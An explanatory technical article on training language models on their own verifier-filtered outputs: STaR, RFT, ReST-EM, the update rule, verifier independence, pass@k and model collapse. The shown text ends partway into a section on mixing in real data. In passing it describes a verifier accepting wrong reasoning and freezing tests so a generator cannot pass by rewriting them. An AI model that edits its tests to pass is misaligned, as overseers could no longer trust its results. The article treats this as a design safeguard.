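# Self-training language models on their own verified outputs: the update rule and the role of an external verifier

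## How the loop works, step by step

Self-training on verified outputs is a way to improve a language model using text it wrote itself. The model, called the generator, produces many answers to a set of prompts. A procedure called the verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and further training makes the generator more likely to produce the accepted ones. One pass of generating, filtering and retraining is called a round, and the developer can run further rounds with the improved model.

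Developers use this method because good human-written solutions are scarce and expensive. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reduced the requirements to a model that can produce samples and a way of scoring them. In this minimal version, people write no new solutions, and the generator could already produce every text in the training set. Any new information comes from the verifier's scores, so the results depend heavily on what the verifier is and how it relates to the model whose outputs it scores.

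### The generator as a probability distribution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along the way gives the probability of a whole output y:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For any question, the generator has a probability distribution over all possible answers, and sampling means drawing one at random from it. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw includes less likely tokens. The network computes a score z for each candidate token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/γ), where γ is the temperature. If two candidates' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined probability at temperature 1, 81% at 0.7, and more than 99% at 0.2. In the extreme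 case, greedy decoding, the generator always takes the top token, so the same prompt always yields the same answer.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on chosen pairs of prompt x and output y. Under maximum likelihood, training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the sum of log p(y | x) over those pairs. Rejected answers are not in this sum. They lose probability only because the probabilities of all possible outputs for a prompt must add up to one, so raising the probability of accepted answers leaves less for the rest.

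### One round on one word problem

Take a grade-school question: "A bakery packs 4 boxes of 6 rolls and sells 9 of the rolls. How many are left?" The correct answer in the key is 15. The developer samples eight solutions from the generator, and a short program compares the final number in each solution with the key.

| Calculation in the solution | Final answer | Samples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
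| 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15 | 15 | 3 | accept |
| 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15 | 15 | 1 | accept |
| 9 + 6 = 15 | 15 | 1 | accept |
| 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 | 2 | reject |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | 1 | reject |

Five solutions pass and form the accepted set for this prompt. The developer fine-tunes the model on them and on the accepted solutions to thousands of other problems. A model that fitted this data perfectly would produce solutions to each prompt in the same proportions as in that prompt's accepted set. The next round starts by sampling from the new model.

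One of the five accepted solutions is incorrect because it adds 9 and 6, which has nothing to do with the bakery. The program accepts it because the total happens to match and the program doesn't check the reasoning. The verifier's true-positive rate, the share of correct solutions it accepts, is 4 out of 4. Its false-positive rate, the share of incorrect solutions it accepts, is 1 out of 4. The difference between them, Youden's J, is 0.75. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 4 out of 5.

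In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran this procedure on similar problems and added two filters. They checked every calculation in Python and dropped solutions with arithmetic errors, and they kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations. Neither filter would remove the bad bakery solution, since 9 + 6 is 15. Removing duplicates would raise its share of the training data for this problem from a fifth to a third.

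In general form the algorithm is short:

1. Start with a model p₀, a set of prompts, and a verifier V(x, y) that returns 1 for accept and 0 for reject.
2. In round t, draw N outputs for each prompt from the previous model, pₜ₋₁.
3. Keep the pairs for which V(x, y) = 1, perhaps thinning them out.
4. Fine-tune by maximum likelihood on the kept pairs to get pₜ.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop when accuracy levels off.

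A prompt on which all N samples fail adds nothing to the training set, so the loop depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the generator already gives to good outputs. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that its loop eventually stopped solving new training problems for this reason. Its remedy, called rationalization, is to show the model the correct answer as a hint, ask it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and train on the reasoning with the hint deleted from the prompt.

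### Where the names come from

The loop is older than its use on language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow tree search, the expert, looks for strong moves, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate them. The apprentice then guides the next search. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, was inspired by expert iteration and replaced the search with an answer key. Yuan and colleagues called the single-round version rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. In the same month, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied a many-round version to machine translation, with a learned scoring model as the filter. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST to accept-or-reject verdicts and called the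 result ReST-EM, after the expectation-maximization algorithm in statistics. The names have since been used less consistently. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, describe RFT as a standard method for training agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, while Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, still use the term expert iteration. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses "rejection fine-tuning" for a procedure in which a separate teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the samples, which is not self-training. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, use the plainer phrase "generate-then-filter".

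### Settings that every version has to choose

The four best-known versions differ mostly in a handful of settings.

| Method | Samples per prompt | What goes into training | Each round trains from | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, greedy | solutions that reach the right answer, including hinted ones | the original model | until accuracy levels off |
| RFT | up to 100 | right answer and right arithmetic, one per equation list | the original model | 1 |
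| ReST | several | outputs above a rising score threshold, plus the original data | the latest model | 1 or 2, each with several training steps |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | at most 10 accepted solutions per problem | the original model | a few |

Drawing more samples per question finds rarer solutions, but each extra sample adds less. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of samples per question from 1 to 100 with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the number of different solutions per question rose from 1.17 to 5.25. Their 33-billion-parameter model was right in about 89 of 100 samples but gave only 2.78 different solutions per question, because it had overfitted the training questions. More recently, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which places a filtering stage between two stages of reinforcement learning, draws only four samples per query.

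A cap on the number of samples kept per problem stops easy problems from dominating the data. With 32 samples per problem, one that the generator solves 90% of the time yields about 29 accepted solutions, while a hard one may yield only one. A cap of 10 reduces that ratio from 29 to 1 to 10 to 1. It also forces a choice among accepted outputs. Singh and colleagues intended their cap to keep the solutions varied. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a system for weather reporting, keeps at most two outputs per question and prefers those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. This ranking is a second filter after the verifier, and it pushes the generator towards brevity even when the verifier gives full credit to both long and short answers.

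Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues restart from the original model to limit overfitting and drift. Gulcehre and colleagues instead continue from the latest model at a lower learning rate, and they keep the original human data in the training mix to limit drift. Restarting resets the parameters, but the effects of earlier rounds still carry over because the training data come from the latest generator.

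Every extra round requires a new batch of samples. To get more out of each batch, Gulcehre and colleagues train on it several times, raising the score threshold each time so that fewer but higher-scoring samples remain.

### What a verifier has access to

An answer matcher compares only the last line of the output with the reference answer. This check takes little compute and its result is hard to dispute, but it requires problems that someone has already solved, and it doesn't check the reasoning.

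Unit tests check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that this is better than comparing the program's text with a reference solution, since two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input.

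A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, so a proof that passes holds for all inputs. But it cannot check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. Wang and colleagues work on this gap by training models to turn programming problems into formal specifications, which define the correct outputs for each input. They accept an output only if the Lean file compiles, the output passes test cases fixed in advance, and language-model judges approve it. In their dataset, the checks caught different faults. A judge rejected 19.6% of the programs that had passed every test, because small test inputs do not expose programs that never finish or run too slowly. Later proof attempts revealed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems that had passed both tests and judges, and a manual review of 300 problems found errors in 21.

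A trained judge, or reward model, relies on what it learned from its training data, often human ratings. Gulcehre and colleagues used one that scores a translation against the source sentence, without a reference translation, and a threshold on the score determines whether the translation passes. A reward model can work where no exact check exists, but its verdicts are predictions about quality.

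Last, the generator can judge its own outputs, acting as a self-verifier. It can give a verdict when prompted, score outputs by its own probabilities, or use a majority vote, where the most common final answer among many samples counts as correct. It has only the prompt, the output and the parameters that produced the output. In the bakery example, the majority vote picks the correct answer, 15. If most samples had added 4 and 6, the vote would have accepted 1 and rejected every correct solution. Self-checking may still be better than no check. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports gains from it where training on the model's unfiltered outputs could do harm.

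All the others are external verifiers, because they judge outputs using something outside the generator. The usual terms obscure this distinction. For example, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-improvement" as a loop that must run without people but may include teacher models, verifiers and reward models.

### Three meanings of "independent"

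A verifier can be independent in the information it uses, the mistakes it makes, or its place in the loop, and it may be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

Independence of information means that the verifier has information the generator lacks, either the reference answer or the result of running the program. Tayal and colleagues point out that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot supply the missing knowledge. Rationalization can remove this independence even if the verifier stays the same, because the generator sees the answer in a hint. A matching final answer is then weak evidence that the reasoning is correct, and Singh and colleagues saw a substantial increase in right answers with wrong reasoning when they tried rationalization.

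Independence of errors means that the verifier does not tend to go wrong on the same outputs as the generator. A second model that knows no more than the first can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. It helps less when both models tend to make the same mistakes, which can easily happen when their training is similar. Even a formal proof that two definitions agree does not catch a mistake they share. Wang and colleagues wrote each definition of a correct output in two forms, one readable and one executable, and proved that the forms agree, but in 9 of the 300 reviewed problems both forms contained the same misunderstanding.

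A verifier is independent of the loop if retraining the generator doesn't change it. An answer key meets this condition, but a self-verifier changes whenever the generator does, so its standards can shift from round to round. Wang and colleagues freeze their test cases before generation begins and check that the output still contains them unaltered, so the generator can't pass by rewriting the tests. A frozen copy of the original generator would also be independent, but it would have no extra information and would start with all the same mistakes. The expert in Anthony and colleagues' Hex player is not independent, because the apprentice guides its search and so changes it with every iteration. But the search follows the rules of Hex, which supply information that the apprentice's guesses lack.

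### Measuring progress and decline

Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single sampled output is correct. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is pass@k. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the bakery example, scored by the answer key, n = 8 and c = 5, so pass@1 is 0.63 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/28, or 0.89. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ, gives 0.86 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

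The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is the loop's room for improvement. Chen and colleagues' code model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Training on verified outputs aims to make the generator solve with one sample the problems it previously needed many samples to solve. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls, the generator has become more reliable on problems it could already solve but has not expanded the range of problems it can solve. Sampling temperature complicates these comparisons because drawing many samples helps only if they differ. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

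Training a model on its own outputs risks model collapse, which *Context Collapse* (2026) describes as a decline in output quality when a model is repeatedly trained on data from its earlier versions instead of independent real data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses the rare cases, from a late stage, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary far less. The basic mechanism is sampling. In a batch of M samples, an outcome with probability below 1/M appears less than once on average. If it doesn't appear, a model trained only on that batch gets no evidence that it was possible.

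Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some of them in conflict. Two groups looked at the same plot, of an image generator whose error doubled and then levelled off, and disagreed about whether it showed collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the alarming results rest on the assumption that developers delete all earlier data after each round. For the loop with a verifier, the most useful definition of collapse is a loss of quality or variety under repeated training on *unfiltered* outputs, because the filter is what the loop adds. A filter can remove wrong answers, but it cannot restore a correct answer that the model did not sample. If no sample in some round adds 6 four times, that solution drops out of the new training data, however good the verifier is.

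## The update rule for a fixed verifier

Suppose the verifier is fixed, meaning that it would give the same output the same verdict in every round. Under ideal conditions, the generator's output distribution after a round can then be calculated from its distribution before the round with a short formula. The formula holds even if some verdicts are wrong, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gains probability exactly as an accepted right answer does.

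### Deriving the rule

For a single prompt x, adding up the probabilities of all accepted outputs, those with V(x, y) = 1, gives the pass rate:

Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) V(x, y)

If the developer draws a very large number of samples, a share Z(x) of them passes. Among those that pass, output y makes up the share

q(y | x) = p(y | x) V(x, y) / Z(x)

This is an ordinary conditional probability: the distribution of the generator's outputs, given that the verifier accepted them.

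Fine-tuning then fits a new model, p_new, to the accepted samples by maximum likelihood. With unlimited samples, the quantity that training maximizes is the average of log p_new over q, and it splits into two parts:

Σ q(y | x) log p_new(y | x) = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p_new)

H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how varied the accepted outputs are, and it doesn't depend on the new model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p), which measures how far p is from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible fit is therefore p_new = q, which gives the update rule:

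**p_new(y | x) = p(y | x) V(x, y) / Z(x)**

In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach the same formula for unlimited samples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) likewise shows that fine-tuning on accepted samples minimizes the divergence from the filtered distribution to the model.

The rule is a projection, as *RL's Razor* (2025) points out. Of all the distributions that put no probability on rejected outputs, q is the closest to the original generator. For any such distribution s,

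KL(s ‖ p) = KL(s ‖ q) + log(1/Z(x))

and the right-hand side is smallest when s = q. An ideal round thus changes the generator only as much as the filter requires, and the size of the change is log(1/Z(x)). At a pass rate of 90% this is 0.11, and at 1% it is 4.6.

Suppose the shares in the bakery example were the generator's true probabilities: 3/8 for multiplying 4 by 6, 1/8 for adding 6 four times, 1/8 for the faulty 9 + 6, and 3/8 for solutions with a wrong final answer. The pass rate is 5/8. After an ideal round, the three accepted solutions have probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the rejected solutions have probability 0. The faulty solution's probability has risen from 12.5% to 20%.

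The derivation assumes unlimited samples and a model that can fit any distribution, separately for every prompt. It also assumes that the developer keeps every accepted sample and samples from the generator's own probabilities. Real runs break all of these conditions. Singh and colleagues, for instance, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If two accepted solutions differ at a single token and the model's probabilities for them are in a ratio of 3 to 1, sampling at 0.7 raises the ratio to 4.8 to 1, and the fine-tuned model learns this sharper ratio. A second round at the same setting raises it to 9.4 to 1. The rule still holds for such a run if p is the distribution the samples actually come from.

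### What an ideal round does

For any two accepted outputs, Z(x) cancels when one divides the rule for the first by the rule for the second:

p_new(y₁ | x) / p_new(y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)

A yes/no verifier doesn't change the relative probabilities of the outputs it accepts. Multiplying was three times as likely as repeated addition before the bakery round, and it still is afterwards. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for reinforcement learning in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. An ideal step, which maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor. So when correct answers become less varied in practice, the cause must be some departure from the ideal step.

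The overall variety of outputs falls even in the ideal case, simply because the wrong answers disappear. Huang and colleagues write the entropy of a model's outputs as

H(p) = h(Z) + Z × H(correct) + (1 − Z) × H(incorrect)

where h(Z) is a small term of at most log 2. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, the entropy of its incorrect answers was usually several times that of its correct ones. Moving probability from incorrect to correct answers then lowers the total with no loss among the correct ones. A drop in overall entropy during training is therefore weak evidence of lost variety. The entropy among correct answers has to be measured separately.

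An output with zero probability stays at zero because the rule only multiplies existing probabilities. A language model gives every text some positive probability, but the update still can't reinforce an output that never appears in a finite sample. Davis and Recht (2025) state in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no version of the algorithm can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

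The rule also reaches its fixed point in one round. The new model produces only outputs with V = 1, so its pass rate under the same verifier is 1, and applying the rule again changes nothing.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that the gain from the round always matches the size of the change in the model. Russo measures this change by the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each output's probability. For whole outputs with yes/no verdicts, the divergence and the relative gain in the pass rate both equal (1 − Z)/Z. In the bakery example, the pass rate rises from 5/8 to 1, a relative gain of 60%, and the divergence is 0.6. Russo concludes that the exact update can never lower the success rate, and that a failure to help is visible because the model barely changes.

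The model writes tokens, not whole outputs, so it helps to see what the rule means for a single token. By Bayes' rule, training multiplies the probability of a token by

(chance of acceptance if the model writes this token) / (chance of acceptance just before it)

In the bakery example, half of the solutions begin with 4 × 6, and three quarters of those pass, compared with 5/8 of all solutions. Their share is therefore multiplied by 0.75/0.625 = 1.2, rising from 50% to 60%. The loop can thus assign credit to individual steps even though the verifier checks only the final answer. But a useless step also becomes more common if it happens to appear in solutions that pass more often than average.

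### Why real runs gain from more rounds

If one ideal round is enough, later rounds should bring no further improvement. Liu and colleagues note that the ideal rule also makes the result after one round independent of the initial model's quality. They observe that neither prediction holds in practice and attribute this to limited samples.

If a prompt has pass rate Z, the chance that at least one of N samples passes is 1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ. With 32 samples, that chance is 27.5% at a pass rate of 1% and 81% at 5%. Nearly three quarters of the prompts with a 1% pass rate therefore contribute no training examples in the first round.

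Those prompts can still benefit from the round because all prompts share the same parameters. Training on solved problems can teach the model a method, or a habit of working step by step, that also raises its pass rate on the unsolved ones. If a prompt's pass rate rises from 1% to 5%, a second batch of 32 samples will probably solve it. The ideal rule has no such effect because it treats each prompt separately. Drawing all 96 samples from the first model would be less effective, since at a constant 1% pass rate they would solve 62% of these prompts. Singh and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction on competition mathematics, where one round with three times the data gave 40.3% and three ordinary rounds gave 41.9%.

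Further rounds can also help because fine-tuning is usually stopped early to avoid overfitting, well before the model reproduces the accepted set. Suppose each round produces a new distribution that is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the ideal one. A pass rate of 20% then rises to 44%, 61% and 73% over three rounds. The gains shrink from 24 points to 17 and then 12 because each round removes the same fraction of the remaining failures.

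Liu and colleagues turn the effect of limited samples into a guarantee. Leaving out a small correction, their lower bound on the success rate after the next round is

1 − γ − C/√(n × V)

where V is the current success rate, n is the number of questions per round, and C is a constant that depends on the model and the confidence level. γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average. About n × V samples pass the filter, and the error from fitting a sample shrinks with the square root of its size. A better model therefore produces more training data, and more data produce a better model. The bound levels off below 1 − γ, so this feedback cannot continue forever. It also rises from round to round only if the starting success rate lies in a middle range. A model that is too weak gets too little data, and one that is already very good can lose more from noisy fitting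 than it gains.

Their experiments with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, show the effect of the budget. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Questions per round | Samples per question | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 27.5 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 27.5 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
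| 2,400 | up to 4 | 27.5 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| 2,400 | up to 16 | 27.5 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 32.9 |

The starting accuracy is far below what this model normally gets on GSM8K, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the accuracy levels. With 600 questions, the first round lowered accuracy, which cannot happen under the ideal rule. With 2,400 questions, three rounds of one sample per question ended slightly higher than one round of up to 16, so adding rounds was a more efficient way to raise accuracy here than adding samples.

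The prediction about a middle range roughly held. Llama-3.2-1B went from 3.0% to 2.7% on GSM8K. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%, while Llama-3.2-3B rose from 37.0% to 54.4%. Gains usually shrink over successive rounds. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) repeated a two-round STaR run four times and measured pass@8. Every run gained less in the second round than in the first, on average about a quarter as much on the easier problems and a little over half as much on the harder ones. The paper's explanation is that the starting model had few reachable solutions left to find.

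More rounds also add sampling noise. Once nearly every output passes, a further round is close to training on unfiltered outputs. Huang and colleagues analyse that case and show that the average change to the parameters is zero, but the expected entropy still falls with each update if the entropy function is concave along the step. As a simplified estimate of the speed, if the new model copies the mix of solutions in n accepted samples, the chance that two of its outputs differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average. With ten accepted samples per problem, that chance falls by an average of 10% per round, or 27% over three rounds. A real model probably loses variety more slowly, because it shares its learning across prompts and doesn't copy each small sample so exactly.

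### The loop as expectation-maximization

The derivation above assumes that the model can fit any distribution. Singh and colleagues' derivation of ReST-EM guarantees improvement even without this assumption. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

The goal is to raise log Z(x), the log-probability that an output passes. Summing over all possible outputs is out of the question, so the method works with a lower bound. For any distribution q over outputs,

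log Z(x) = log Σ q(y | x) × [p(y | x) V(x, y) / q(y | x)] ≥ Σ q(y | x) log [p(y | x) V(x, y) / q(y | x)]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Call the right-hand side L(p, q). The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. **Expectation step.** Hold the model pₜ fixed and choose the q that maximizes L. The answer is q = pₜV/Z, the distribution of accepted samples. The term in square brackets then equals Z for every accepted output, so the bound becomes exact and L(pₜ, q) = log Z.
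2. **Maximization step.** Hold q fixed and choose the model that maximizes L. The model appears only in the term Σ q log p, so this step is maximum likelihood on the accepted samples.

Together the steps give

log Z after the round ≥ L(pₜ₊₁, q) ≥ L(pₜ, q) = log Z before the round

The middle inequality requires only that the new model fit the accepted samples at least as well as the old one. Summing it over prompts guarantees that the average of log Z does not fall. The guarantee holds only if there are enough samples to represent q, which is how Liu and colleagues' model could get worse with 600 questions.

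There is a gap between this derivation and the training objective that Singh and colleagues go on to use. In the derivation, q adds up to one for every prompt, so all prompts count equally. The objective weights each sample by its reward and doesn't divide by Z(x), so a prompt with many accepted samples counts for more. Improvement is still guaranteed, but of a different quantity. Because log u is never greater than u − 1,

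Σ pₜ(y | x) V(x, y) log [pₜ₊₁(y | x) / pₜ(y | x)] ≤ Z after the round − Z before the round

If the new model makes the left side positive on average over prompts, the average pass rate must have risen. Dividing by Z(x) keeps the average logarithm of the pass rate from falling, and leaving the division out does the same for the average pass rate itself.

### The loop as a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues read STaR as an approximate form of reinforcement learning. The objective is the average pass rate over the training problems, and training follows its gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises it fastest. Since ∇p = p∇log p,

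∇Z(x) = Σ V(x, y) ∇p(y | x) = average over samples of V(x, y) ∇log p(y | x)

Ordinary fine-tuning on y computes the factor ∇log p(y | x), and V sets this factor to zero for rejected outputs. Filtering and then taking one small fine-tuning step is therefore REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones.

STaR departs from this in two ways. It uses the single greedy output instead of random samples, which reduces noise but biases the search towards what the model already prefers. It also takes many steps on one batch, although the formula is exact only for the first step, when the samples still come from the current model. Enough of these steps lead to the projection derived earlier. Methods therefore range from a single policy-gradient step to a full round of the loop, depending on how long they train before drawing new samples.

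### How much a hard prompt counts

Dividing by the pass rate changes the gradient to

∇Z(x) / Z(x) = ∇log Z(x) = average of ∇log p(y | x) over accepted samples only

Davis and Recht use this identity to distinguish two similar-looking algorithms. Training does gradient ascent on the success rate if the developer averages over all samples, counting rejected ones as zeros, and on the logarithm of that rate if the developer averages over only the accepted samples for each prompt.

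Normalization matters most for hard prompts. Suppose a single parameter z determines whether the model picks the right approach, and the pass rate is Z = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Without normalization, the update follows the gradient of Z, which is Z(1 − Z). This is 0.0099 for a prompt with a 1% pass rate, about 25 times smaller than the 0.25 for a prompt at 50%. With normalization, the update follows the gradient of log Z, which is 1 − Z. The values are then 0.99 and 0.5, so the gradient for the hard prompt is about twice as large.

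No finite sample delivers the full effect, because a prompt with no accepted sample has no gradient at all. Tajwar and colleagues worked out what happens instead in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The logarithm has the expansion

log Z = −[(1 − Z) + (1 − Z)²/2 + (1 − Z)³/3 + …]

and (1 − Z)ᵏ is the chance that k samples all fail. Averaging over the accepted samples among N draws follows, on average, the gradient of the first N terms. With one draw this is ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@1. Further draws add pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/3 and onwards. Extra samples therefore change the objective itself, where without normalization they would only reduce noise. The weight on ∇Z comes out as the chance of solving the prompt divided by its pass rate:

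| Pass rate | Chance that 32 samples solve it | Weight without normalization | Weight with normalization, 32 samples | Weight with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 1 | 31.5 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 27.5% | 1 | 27.5 | 100 |
| 5% | 81% | 1 | 16.1 | 20 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 100% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the self-training loop, the developer makes this choice implicitly when building the training set. Pooling all accepted samples corresponds to the column without normalization. Keeping one accepted sample per solved prompt corresponds on average to the normalized column for 32 samples. Singh and colleagues' cap of ten samples per problem falls between these two.

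Whether the extra weight on hard prompts helps is less settled. In a maze task, Tajwar and colleagues found that their normalized method with 4 samples per prompt beat RLOO, a standard method without the normalization, even when RLOO used 128. But *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that averaging over accepted samples did significantly worse than five alternatives in one test. One of those alternatives used the same weight of 1/Z with a less noisy estimate of the gradient, so noise is a more likely cause than the weighting. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. A flexible enough model has the same optimum under either objective, a pass rate of 1 on every prompt, so the choice can only affect how training reaches that optimum and how a less flexible model trades off performance between prompts.

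### Graded scores

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. Let w(x, y) be a non-negative weight, which can also stand for the probability of accepting y. The derivation goes through unchanged with w in place of V, and repeating the rule multiplies by w each time:

pₜ(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × w(x, y)ᵗ

A yes/no verifier is the special case in which w is 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a higher power doesn't change it, so the distribution stops changing after one round. With graded scores, every round shifts the distribution further. Suppose 10% of outputs score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6. The odds of the higher-scoring group grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, so its share reaches 46% after five rounds and 87% after ten.

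The same formula covers a verifier whose verdicts vary at random, such as a judge that accepts a given answer 60% of the time. Similarly, when an agent uses tools, training changes what the model writes but not what the tools return. Even the best action may therefore succeed only 90% of the time, so training takes more than one round.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that the repeated rule converges on the best outputs among those with positive probability at the start. For a single decision, with scores between 0 and 1, the average score comes within ε of the best after at most

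log[(1 − D)/(Dε)] / log E

rounds, where D is the starting probability of the best outputs and E is the best score divided by the second best. With D = 10%, E = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, this is 17 rounds. Starting from 1% adds only six more. Near-ties are what slow the process down: if E is 1.01, the formula gives 684 rounds, although a second bound that ignores E brings the limit down to 231. For long sequences of decisions Brun and Sun's guarantee is much weaker. The number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε, and the power depends on the problem.

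This result answers a question that Russo had left open, but part of the answer was already known. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had proved convergence for an earlier robotics method that uses an equivalent update. Their proof assumes no function approximation, so each situation has its own freely adjustable probabilities, which isn't true of neural networks.

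Developers often avoid the slow convergence by setting a threshold and accepting everything above it. This turns the score back into a yes/no verdict and restores the large first step. Russo warns that a threshold can also move training away from the real goal. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.7, and another scores 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. A threshold of 0.8 rejects every sample of the first strategy and keeps some of the second, so the average score drops from 0.7 towards 0.4.

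### Choosing the best of several candidates

People often filter outputs by comparison. An image generator shows four pictures, the user keeps one, and the chosen pictures end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop. In their model the user sees K candidates and picks candidate y with probability

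e^r(y) / [e^r(y₁) + … + e^r(y_K)]

where r is a fixed score for how much people like an output. When K is large, the denominator is almost the same for every batch, so the chance of being picked is proportional to e^r(y). The update rule is then the graded rule with w = e^r, and after t rounds

pₜ(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(t × r(y))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model on people's preferences, maximizes the average score minus β × KL(p ‖ p₀), a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The solution is p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). In the limit of many candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining produce the same distribution as this solution with β = 1/t. No one has to write down r, and the model never trains on a rejected candidate. One round corresponds to β = 1 and ten rounds to β = 0.1, so stopping early keeps the model close to where it started.

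Selection is weaker with fewer candidates. With K candidates, an output's probability can grow by at most a factor of K in one round, and the average of e^r rises by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r divided by its maximum. This minimum rise is half as large with two candidates as with a very large number, and three quarters as large with four. The average stops rising once all outputs score the same, because the variance is then zero.

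Over repeated rounds, probability concentrates on the set of top-scoring outputs. These outputs all have the same score, so each round multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Their total probability grows, but their proportions relative to one another stay the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that pₜ converges to p₀ restricted to this set, provided that p₀ gives the set nonzero probability. A yes/no filter that accepted only top-scoring outputs would produce the same distribution in one ideal round.

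Convergence on the top scorers is desirable only if the score captures everything that matters. Ferbach and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated pictures in each round. When the score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds, as the theory predicts. They then scored each picture by the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. This score isn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more unequal with every round. Both tests used image models. Liu and colleagues object that the theory doesn't closely match the trends in mathematical reasoning, because it doesn't account for limited samples.

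### What mixing in real data changes

Adding a fixed share a of real data to each round's training set changes the rule to

pₜ₊₁ = a × p_real + (1 − a) × (filtered pₜ)

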